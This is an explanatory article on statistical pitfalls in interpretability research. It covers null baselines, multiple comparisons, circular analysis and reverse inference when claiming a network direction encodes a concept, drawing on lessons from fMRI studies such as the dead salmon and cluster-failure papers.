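# Null baselines and false discovery in claims that a network direction encodes a concept

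## What it means to say that a direction encodes a concept

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, often report that a particular direction in a network's internal space encodes a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, the location of a city or the honesty of an answer. A null baseline is the result that the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. A false discovery is a reported finding when there was nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random numbers in place of all its trained weights, so that the network had learned nothing. Some directions in it still correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the usual threshold for significance.

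### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of *d* numbers, called an activation. In many mid-sized models, *d* is 4,096. A direction is a vector of length one in the same *d*-dimensional space. An activation's score on a direction is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. One activation has scores on many directions at once. In the example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an input about the Matterhorn might score high on separate directions for tallness, pyramids and peaks.

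The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong version, that networks represent every feature this way, has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features this way, is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it names the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature. The definition can greatly affect the result. In a small network trained on records of Othello games, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when trained to distinguish black stones from white ones, while classifiers of the same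 kind reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

### Three ways to get a direction

The probe is the oldest of the common methods. A researcher collects activations for inputs with and without the concept, trains a linear classifier to tell them apart, and takes the classifier's weights as the direction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this for image networks, using photographs of striped things and random photographs, and called the result a concept activation vector. They also noted that a randomly chosen set of images yields a vector too. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate the examples perfectly however they are labeled, so a perfect fit to the training examples is no evidence that the direction encodes the concept.

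A simpler method skips the classifier and subtracts one average from another:

*w* = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, rescales this difference to length one and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer a model. Computing the difference takes little enough compute to repeat for many concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) builds such vectors for 1,036 concepts, each from stories that pair the concept with its opposite. The difference in means and the probe's weights generally point in different directions. If the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear classifier has weights Σ⁻¹*w* rather than *w*, where *w* is the difference in means. So a probe can put weight on a dimension that carries no information about the concept, because that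 dimension helps to cancel noise in another one.

Both methods start from a concept and need labels for it. A sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled activations. It has two parts, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write as

*z* = σ(*x* W_enc + b_enc)  and  *x̂* = *z* W_dec + b_dec

Here *x* is the activation, and *z* is a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the rows of W_dec, and training penalises both the error in *x̂* and the number of non-zero entries in *z*. Each decoder row is a candidate direction. Researchers prefer these rows to the encoder's weights, which are hard to interpret for the same reason as probe weights. The encoder detects latents, so its weights may reflect noise that it has to cancel, whereas the decoder rebuilds the activation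 from its rows.

A researcher using a probe or a difference in means chooses the concept first and then computes one direction for it. A sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands of directions, and the researcher searches for concepts to match them, usually by having a language model describe the inputs that activate each latent.

### Four things "encodes" can mean

Authors use the word "encodes" for at least four claims, each with its own usual test.

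| Claim | What it asserts | Usual test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readout | Scores on the direction predict the concept's labels | Accuracy on examples kept out of training |
| Activity | The direction is active when the concept is present, and seldom otherwise | Inspecting or counting the inputs with high scores |
| Control | Changing the direction changes the model's behaviour | Steering: adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs |
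| Use | The network itself relies on the direction in its ordinary work | Ablation: removing the direction and measuring the change in output |

The division has a longer history in the study of brains and minds. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal states that only carry information from states whose information is useful for a goal, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that the system uses. The retina's output contains all the information needed to identify an object, but not in a form that a linear classifier can extract. A successful linear probe therefore shows that information is present and in a convenient format, but not that anything downstream takes advantage of that format.

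Readout also doesn't settle which concept the score measures. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. The score T + 0.5N is 1 or 1.5 when the service is good and 0 or 0.5 when it is bad, so it ranks every good-service review above every bad-service one, just as T does. But it also changes whenever the review's opinion of the food changes. Klein then trained probes for service on activations from the model Qwen2.5-7B, using reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, rewriting only the food opinion shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe.

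Activity is stricter than readout in one respect. A probe only has to separate the two sets of examples it is given, but a direction that is active for a concept should distinguish it from everything else in ordinary text. This requires both precision (when the direction is active, the concept is usually present) and recall (when the concept is present, the direction is usually active). For example, a latent that is active on every text about sport has high recall for baseball but low precision.

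Control can fail where the other two succeed. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a condition that could be read from the activations of Google's Gemma model, but steering along the direction failed to control the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent an input score, for how well its activations match the words associated with it, and an output score, for how well those words match its effect on generated text. Latents with high output scores steered the model well, while those with high input scores did relatively little, even when they looked relevant to the concept. In tests by Wu and colleagues, methods such as the difference in means were best at detecting concepts, but prompting beat every other method at steering. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both, though Jørgensen and Hansen used human-tagged data to choose and label the latents and got much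 better steering, close to that of a standard fine-tuning method.

Use is the hardest of the four to establish. Steering can push an activation to values it never takes on real text, so a change in behaviour shows that the network *can* respond to the direction, not that it ordinarily does. A more direct approach is to find the direction with a probe, remove it and measure how much performance drops, a method that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces to Elazar and colleagues. Removal can also mislead, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input into two internal units and switches its output on if either unit is on. Removing one unit changes nothing, although each unit is sufficient to produce the output.

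Some philosophers require still more. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from Harding: the activations carry information about the concept, the system uses that information, and the activations could in principle misrepresent a given input. The paper accepts criteria close to the first two but drops the requirement that error be possible.

### Null distributions and p-values

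All four claims rest on some number: an accuracy, a share of matching examples, a change in output. The number means little until one knows what it would have been without the effect. The null hypothesis is the statement that the effect is absent, for instance that the labels have nothing to do with the activations. The null distribution is the spread of values the number takes when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a value at least as large as the observed one. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.)

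Effect size is how far the observed value lies from the null values, in raw units or in standard deviations of the null distribution. Like the p-value, it depends on the null. Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy, while guessing gives 50% and probes on untrained networks reach 77%. The effect is then 30 percentage points relative to guessing and 3 relative to untrained networks. Nulls can also come from shuffled labels or random directions, and comparing against each one tests a different hypothesis.

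In a study with many tests, the family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one test gives a false positive. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among all positive results.

For activations there is seldom a textbook formula for the null distribution, so researchers simulate it. They run the procedure B times with the effect removed, count how many of the B values are at least as large as the observed one, and compute

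p = (1 + number of null draws at least as large as the observed value) / (B + 1)

With B = 20 null draws, an observed value that exceeds every draw has p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one draw matches or exceeds the observed value, p doubles to 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four draws match or exceed the observed value (5/101 is about 0.0495).

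The ones are added because, under the null hypothesis, the observed value is just one more draw. It is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes top with probability 1/(B + 1), not zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding the original, unshuffled arrangement to the list of draws gives the same formula. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows what happens in genetics when the ones are left out. If 30,000 genes have no effect and each is tested with 1,000 shuffles, about 30 will score higher than all their shuffles by chance and get a p-value of exactly zero, which no later correction can remove.

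The smallest p-value the formula can give also limits what a search can prove. When someone tests 10,000 directions, the crudest way to guard against even one false positive is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. Each direction then needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less, which takes at least 199,999 null draws per direction.

### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

One null distribution with a simple formula is that of the cosine between a fixed direction *u* and a direction *v* drawn uniformly from all directions in *d* dimensions. If both are written as unit vectors, the cosine is their inner product. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) suggests treating *u* as the north pole, which loses no generality because the sphere looks the same from every side. The cosine is then the first coordinate of *v*. The squares of the *d* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same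 average, so each averages 1/*d*. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*.

The cosine between a uniformly random direction and a fixed direction *u* has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for *d* = 4,096. Its distribution is very close to a normal curve, so about 95% of random directions lie within about two degrees of a right angle to *u*. Chance alone would therefore give a cosine near zero between two concept directions. A cosine as small as 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero if uniformly random directions are the right comparison. They often aren't, because real activations spread much further along some directions than others.

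Searching through many directions turns up larger cosines by chance. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived how close the closest pair in a set of random directions will be. For 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, their result puts the largest cosine at about 0.09, nearly six times the typical size, because there are 134 million pairs to choose from.

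### A concept found in noise

Suppose an analyst has 40 short texts, 20 of which mention the sea. Because of a bug she doesn't know about, her activation file contains only random numbers, 4,096 for each text. She draws 10,000 random directions, scores every text on each one, and computes the correlation between each direction's scores and the "sea" label.

A correlation between two lists of 40 numbers is itself a cosine, taken after subtracting each list's mean. That subtraction leaves 39 dimensions, so the correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√39, or 0.16. About 500 of the 10,000 directions will pass the 0.05 threshold, and about ten will pass 0.001. The strongest correlation will be around 0.58 in absolute value, and if it is negative she can flip the direction's sign. This direction will score a random sea text above a random other text about 84% of the time. Most of its top-scoring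 texts will mention the sea, so it will look like a sea direction.

If she checks the result by shuffling the labels 100 times and recomputing the correlation for that direction alone, probably no shuffled correlation will reach 0.58, and she'll report p = 0.0099. If she instead repeats the whole search after every shuffle and keeps the highest of the 10,000 correlations, those highest values will mostly fall between 0.54 and 0.65.

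## How brain imaging dealt with multiple comparisons and circular analysis

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain in small cubes called voxels. One image contains tens or hundreds of thousands of voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one separately for whether it was more active during task A than during task B. Scoring 10,000 directions against a concept label similarly involves many separate tests. From 2009, neuroscientists publicly debated how many of their results were noise, and several of the tests they devised apply to directions with little change.

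### A dead fish in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon while giving it a task designed for humans. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, in 10-second blocks separated by 12 seconds of rest, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between photographs and rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and requiring at least three neighbouring voxels to pass together. Sixteen voxels passed. Most of the apparent activity was in a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity, and the journal version also reports a smaller cluster in the spinal column.

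With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Sixteen passed, which is not much more surprising, because the researchers had smoothed the images, as most labs do, and smoothing makes neighbouring voxels share noise and pass together. When they instead controlled the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxel passed, even with the limit relaxed from 0.05 to 0.25.

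*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001 as the common standard of early fMRI work. That is 50 times stricter than the 0.05 most sciences use. Bennett and colleagues reviewed fMRI papers from 2008 and found that 67 of 260 papers in *NeuroImage* and 10 of 25 in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* did not correct for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not corrected. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a wider count, in which 41% of 241 papers from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

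Researchers had a reason to avoid strict correction, since it misses true effects. Dividing 0.05 by 50,000 voxels gives a threshold of one in a million, or a z-score of about 4.75. A voxel whose response to the task averages a z-score of 3.5 would pass p < 0.001 about two times in three, but would pass the corrected threshold only about one time in ten. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* calls this kind of correction far too conservative because it treats voxels as independent when neighbouring voxels aren't. Bennett and colleagues agreed, and recommended false discovery rate control or methods that account for the smoothness of the image. They also accepted a lenient threshold for picking a region in one half of the data if the researcher then tests that region in the other half.

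### Picking voxels by the number you then report

Correction decides which voxels to believe in. It doesn't make the numbers reported for those voxels accurate. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, a paper that first circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", started from results that looked too good. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region. But noise in either measurement pulls a correlation down:

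observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Personality questionnaires seldom have a reliability above 0.8, and voxel measurements seldom exceed 0.7. Even a perfect relationship should therefore produce a correlation of about 0.75. Vul and colleagues found 55 papers with 274 significant correlations, many of them above that ceiling, and asked the researchers how they had computed the correlations. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had selected voxels because they correlated with the questionnaire and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

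Vul and colleagues simulated a case of pure noise, with ten people, one questionnaire score each and 10,000 voxels of random numbers. A voxel needs a correlation above about 0.71 to pass a one-sided test at p < 0.01, and about 100 voxels will pass by chance. Their average correlation is 0.78, because the test excludes every voxel below 0.71. If the analyst first averages the activity of those 100 voxels and then correlates the average with the questionnaire scores, the correlation rises above 0.99. Averaging cancels the noise that differs between voxels but keeps the part that happens to match the scores, which all the selected voxels share. If the same ten people were scanned again, the expected correlation in those voxels would be zero.

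The same error can create a difference between groups. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which insula activity correlated with self-reported jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03). The researchers had chosen the spot because it had the highest correlation in men. Only the women's figure was unbiased, so the contrast would have appeared in random data too. Researchers make the same kind of comparison when they pick a latent because it separates texts about one concept and then note that it hardly responds to another.

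Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, gave the error its general name and showed that it can occur even when the training and test data appear to be separate. They scanned people who were looking at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs to predict the task and the object category from the voxels, and tested it on the even-numbered runs. But they had first chosen the voxels using all the runs. Accuracy was above 90% for both task and category, and it was just as high when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they chose the voxels from independent data instead, accuracy on the random numbers fell to the 50% expected by chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to about 75% for category and to chance for task. The category finding was therefore real but exaggerated,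 and the task finding was entirely an artefact, which no one could have told from the original accuracies.

The error can matter even when the region is real. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located it by the contrast A minus D, with proper correction, and then tested A against B in the selected voxels. The test was significant in 20 of 100 simulations instead of the expected five, because voxels whose noise happened to favour A were more likely to be selected. Of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this type. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since the distortion might be small or irrelevant to those claims.

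Lieberman, Berkman and Wager answered Vul in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step method. The search, with its threshold, is the test, and the correlation that researchers quote or plot afterwards only describes the result. Vul's survey had asked about that description. Their argument supports the claim that an effect exists, provided the threshold really corrects for the search, but it doesn't justify the size of the reported correlation. Vul and colleagues had pointed out that almost everyone reads a correlation as a measure of how strong an effect is, whereas nobody reads a t-value of 13.2 that way. They also doubted that the thresholds corrected for the search, because many papers relied on a minimum cluster size that may have corrected for very little. In their reply, according to Discover's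 *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, they treated this as a separate error, probably the more serious one, though at that point they knew of only two papers that had made it.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" more broadly, for studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery. He estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. He proposes building existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing whether the new finding adds anything to it. For a direction in a language model, the existing knowledge may simply be which words the text contains.

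### Brains at rest as null data

Before 2015, researchers had mostly tested their statistical software on simulated noise, which is much simpler than the noise in real scans. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, used real scans of 396 healthy people lying in a scanner with no task. They invented a task schedule, such as ten seconds on and ten seconds off, and analysed the scans as though the people had followed it. They also split people at random into two groups and tested for a difference. Any effect reported in either case was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings, almost two million analyses in all, and counted how many reported an effect. With the family-wise error rate set at 5%, about 5% should have.

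Tests of single voxels passed the check and were often too cautious, but cluster inference, the most popular method, failed it. In cluster inference, the software keeps every voxel that passes a first threshold, then tests whether the remaining voxels form clumps larger than chance would produce. With a first threshold of p = 0.01, up to 60% of the null analyses gave a false positive. A first threshold of p = 0.001 brought the rate much lower, though usually still above 5%. An informal rule common at the time, p < 0.001 plus a cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres (about the size of the one in the salmon), gave false positives in 50–90% of analyses with all but one of the software tools.

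The problem was the formula for how large a chance cluster can be, which assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve and that the image is equally smooth everywhere. In real scans, distant voxels are much more correlated than a Gaussian curve predicts, so noise forms larger clusters than the formula allows. A permutation test needs neither assumption. It shuffles which people belong to which group, leaves each person's brain map intact, and records the resulting clusters. Each shuffled dataset has the same spatial correlations as the real one because it consists of the same maps. In comparisons between two groups, the permutation test had the intended false positive rate of 5%.

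The permutation test did worse with a single group. With no group labels to shuffle, it flips the sign of each person's map at random, which is valid only if the errors are symmetric around zero. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tried six repairs, and none worked for every dataset. Cleaning artefacts out of the scans with a trained classifier and using a two-sided test eventually worked, although the classifier first had to be retrained for one of the three datasets. Sign flipping is also a natural way to test a direction built from pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, but it has the same weakness. If the texts with the concept are also consistently longer, the flipped pairs don't reproduce that difference, and the test will give a positive result for the concept even if the direction encodes only length.

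In the 2018 paper, Eklund and colleagues also ran 18,000 null analyses with one of the standard formulas, then tightened the significance level from 5% to 1%. This removed about three in ten false positives, whereas correct p-values would have removed four out of five. P-values from the wrong null distribution become less accurate farther into the tail, and testing 10,000 directions requires a threshold very far into the tail.

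*Cluster failure*, as published in 2016, was partly responsible for the dispute over what its findings meant for the literature, because it implied that the problem affected some 40,000 studies, the size of the entire fMRI literature. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the blog of his research group, NISOx, Nichols wrote that he regretted the number and estimated a better one. He assumed that 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data. Of those, 59% corrected for multiple comparisons, 79% of the papers that corrected used cluster inference, and 24% of that group used the lenient first threshold, which leaves about 3,500 papers. By the same arithmetic, around 13,000 papers had used no correction at all, so inflated corrected p-values did not affect them. The journal at first declined to print a correction on the grounds that it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later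 agreed.

Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, explained that a family-wise error rate of 70% covers only analyses with nothing to find, so it does not mean that 70% of reported findings are false. Maintainers of AFNI, one of the three software packages tested, complained in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) that dwelling on the highest rates had made the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". Other critics objected that the invented tasks had a single type of event and the same timing for everyone. Eklund and colleagues reran the analyses with two event types and then with timing that varied from person to person, but the error rates did not fall.

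### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even a correctly calculated p-value is valid only if the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) examined how much the choice of analysis matters by giving 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions under risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was significantly active in relation to some feature of the task, and the teams reached different answers. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) has since made the problem easier to study by releasing all the maps produced by running 24 typical processing pipelines on data from the same 1,080 people.

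A researcher looking for a direction has similar analysis choices. Four layers, three choices of token and two ways of computing the direction make 24 pipelines. If these were independent, at least one would reach p < 0.05 by luck 71% of the time. They aren't independent, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%, and a reader who sees only the best-scoring pipeline can't calculate it.

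### Spin tests

Some studies compare two maps of the brain, for example to test whether regions with a thicker cortex also express more of some gene. Shuffling the values on one map gives a poor null distribution because it removes the map's smoothness, and two unrelated smooth maps often correlate, just as two unrelated trends over time do. If 10,000 points on the cortex behave like 50 independent patches, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.14, but shuffling the points individually would give 0.01.

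The spin test moves a brain map's values to the wrong places while keeping their smoothness. Software inflates the folded surface of the cortex into a sphere, rotates one of the maps by a random amount, and recomputes the correlation. After a thousand rotations, the researcher compares the real correlation with those from the rotated maps. The method has limits because part of the map can rotate into a gap where there is no cortex, and structures deep in the brain aren't on the sphere.

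A spin test randomly rotates a map on the cortex, which preserves the structure that makes chance agreement likely. In activation space, that structure is the uneven spread of real activations. Randomly rotating a direction there does not preserve it, because the result is a uniformly random direction. A closer counterpart of the spin test is to draw a random direction with the same covariance as the real activations.

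### Directions are not voxels

The resting-state test transfers best to neural networks. A researcher runs the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and the search for the best direction, on a case where the effect is absent, and counts how often it produces a finding. This is far easier with networks than with brains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls that are easy to build and have no equivalent in a living person: random weights throughout the network, random weights in one block only, randomly rotated activations, and checkpoints saved partway through training.

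The rule against circular analysis also applies to network directions, and researchers there have less excuse for breaking it. Splitting 20 people into two groups of ten loses much of a brain imaging study's statistical power, and scanning another 20 is expensive. Getting activations for another few thousand texts usually takes little compute. If a latent was chosen because it was the best of 16,384 at picking out texts about the sea, it has to be scored on new texts to avoid a score inflated by that choice.

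Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Voxels form a fixed list, so the number of tests is known, while a probe searches a continuous space of directions in one fit. Voxels also have neighbours, so a cluster of them can count as evidence, but latents have no such layout. A network run twice on the same text under the same settings gives essentially the same activations, so there is no equivalent of scanner noise, and the randomness comes from the researcher's choice of texts. A small p-value therefore supports a claim about other texts from the same source, in that one network. Scanning more people would correspond to training more networks from different random starts, which few researchers can afford for a large model.

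The salmon analogy is misleading in one respect, because a network with random weights does have information about its input. The dead fish had no information about the photographs it was shown, so its active voxels were due to chance, and correction removed them. The network computes its activations from the text, so different words produce different activations. If happy reviews use different words from angry ones, some direction will separate them, even on new examples. Correcting for multiple comparisons can't remove that result, because the correlation is real. Only a comparison with the untrained network can show that training had nothing to do with it.

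## Reverse inference from an active region or feature to a concept

Even if a correlation between a direction and a concept survives correction for multiple comparisons and comparison with an untrained network, it may not justify naming the direction after the concept. The experiment shows that the direction tends to be active when the concept is present. But once the direction has that name, people who see it active on a new text conclude that the concept is present. Neuroscientists call this step reverse inference, and they were debating it before the dead salmon fMRI study.

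### Poldrack's argument

A typical brain imaging experiment shows that region Z is active when process X is under way. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described an "epidemic" of papers that instead inferred X from activity in Z. In one study, people who punished a cheating partner in a money game showed activity in the dorsal striatum, and the researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding. Another study found more activity in the striatum of rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

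As a deduction, this is invalid. Rain wets the grass, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have left a sprinkler on. The inference would be valid only if nothing except X ever activated Z. Poldrack didn't think this made it worthless, since scientists seldom rely on pure deduction. He asked how much evidence activity in Z provides for X, and used Bayes' rule to answer:

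P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X) is the prior, the probability before seeing the scan that process X is under way, and P(X | Z) is the posterior, the probability after seeing activity in region Z. The ratio of P(Z | X) to P(Z | not X) is the Bayes factor, the number by which activity in Z multiplies the odds of X. If Z is active 80% of the time whether or not X is under way, the Bayes factor is 1 and activity in Z is no evidence for X.

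Poldrack's worked example was Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. He searched BrainMap, a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity within a 20-millimetre cube in that region.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

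The region was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.46% of the others, a Bayes factor of 2.3. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.0846 × 0.5) = 0.69

Poldrack follows the statistician Harold Jeffreys in treating a Bayes factor below 3 as weak evidence and one above 10 as strong.

Even a posterior of 0.69 is usually too high because, as Poldrack pointed out, researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task doesn't directly manipulate, so the prior should be low. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity gives a posterior of only 0.20. In the database, fewer than half of the comparisons that activated the region (166 of 365) were about language. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube against 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one, but the area that researchers usually call Broca's is about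 as large as a 28-millimetre cube.

The inference stayed popular outside the journals too. In 2011 *The New York Times* ran an article that cited activity in the insula, a fold deep in the cortex, as evidence that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists signed a letter objecting that several mental processes can activate the insula, and that studies of decision making link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

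### Narrower tasks, no priors and more data

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, argued that reverse inference can work if the probabilities come only from studies of the same task. Suppose a region is active in 60% of reading experiments in which people sound words out and in 5% of those in which they don't. Within reading, the Bayes factor is 12, however many unrelated tasks also activate the region. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted this analysis but objected that researchers rarely draw such inferences within one familiar task and usually draw them where they don't know what to expect. He also disowned the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had begun to appear in peer reviews.

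According to Calzavarini and Cevolani's survey of the debate, *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed doing without the prior. On his likelihoodist view, evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. By Poldrack's counts, activity in the cube favours "language" over "no language" by 2.3 to 1, with no need to guess how probable language was beforehand. This works well when two theories of a task predict different processes. But it only compares hypotheses, so it can't establish that a process is probably under way, which is how most people would understand a label on a brain region or a latent.

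A third reply was to measure selectivity on a much larger scale. Neurosynth, a database launched in 2011, automatically collects activation coordinates and frequently used words from published papers, and it covered more than 11,000 papers by 2015. For each point in the brain and each of over 3,000 terms, it estimates how often papers that use the term report activity there and how often other papers do. It then applies Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5 for every term. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, is selective for pain. Of all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight locations they examined.

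Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). He explained that a z-score measures how strong the evidence for an association is, not how strong the association is. Many imaging studies have investigated pain, so its z-scores tend to be large. Similarly, a drug trial with 3,000 patients may produce a smaller p-value than a talking therapy trial with 100, but this doesn't show that the drug works better. When Yarkoni ranked terms by posterior probability instead, "pain" was no longer the top term in most of the region. At one point in the region, "experiencing" ranked highest at 86%, followed by "pain" at 82% and "empathic" at 81%.

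All of these percentages depend on the prior of 0.5. Wager, Atlas and colleagues, in *Pain in the ACC?*, read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near another of the supposedly pain-selective points. Only 12% were about pain, roughly the same share as for language, emotion, attention or memory. Most of the gap between 82% and 12% comes from the prior. Calzavarini and Cevolani estimate that 3.5% of imaging studies concern pain. With a prior of 0.5, a posterior of 82% implies a Bayes factor of 4.6. With a prior of 3.5%, the same Bayes factor gives a posterior of 14%.

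In *Reply to Wager et al*, Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) defended posteriors computed with "fair priors". They had a point, since the number of laboratories that study pain is a poor guide to how often people are in pain, but a prior of 0.5 is no better. Choosing a prior is much less of a problem with language models, because a researcher who specifies which body of text a claim is about can count how often the concept occurs in it.

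### The same calculation for a latent

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a latent that is active on 90% of texts about the sea and on 1% of other texts, and that one text in 1,000 is about the sea. Among 100,000 texts, 100 are about the sea and the latent is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 999 of the other 99,900. So when the latent is active, the probability that the text is about the sea is

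90 / (90 + 999) = 0.083

The Bayes factor is 90, far above Jeffreys's threshold for strong evidence. Yet inferring "sea" whenever this latent is active would be wrong about 11 times in 12. The inference would be right at least half the time only if the latent were active on no more than 0.09% of other texts.

A balanced test set overstates how reliably an active latent indicates a concept that is rare in ordinary text. With 500 texts about the sea and 500 others, the latent is active on about 450 of the first group and five of the second, so 99% of the texts that activate it are about the sea. That share would be lower in a corpus with a smaller proportion of texts about the sea, even though the latent is the same.

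Looking only at the texts that activate a latent most strongly also hides how often it activates on texts unrelated to the concept, even when the texts come from ordinary data. Suppose a latent activates on 90 texts about the sea and 999 other texts, but activates strongly on half of the sea texts and only five of the others. Then 45 of the 50 strongest examples are about the sea. A person or language model shown ten of those 50 will see about nine sea texts and label the latent "the sea", without seeing any of the 994 other texts that activate it more weakly. The strongest examples also don't show how many sea texts fail to activate the latent.

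One could defend the label by restricting it to strong activations, where it is right 90% of the time. This narrower claim is reasonable, but it needs a stated threshold and leaves most of the latent's activity unexplained. A random sample of all the texts that activate the latent would have exposed the problem, because only about one in 12 would have been about the sea.

### One neuron, three meanings

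Both the base rate and the rate of false alarms depend on the collection of texts, so a label can be right for one collection and wrong for another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this with single neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. These neurons are individual entries in the activation, not latents of a sparse autoencoder. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources, took one activation of 768 numbers per sentence from the last layer, and looked at which sentences gave a chosen neuron its highest values.

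The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each dataset. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone with only one of these datasets would have labeled the neuron confidently, with no reason to doubt the label.

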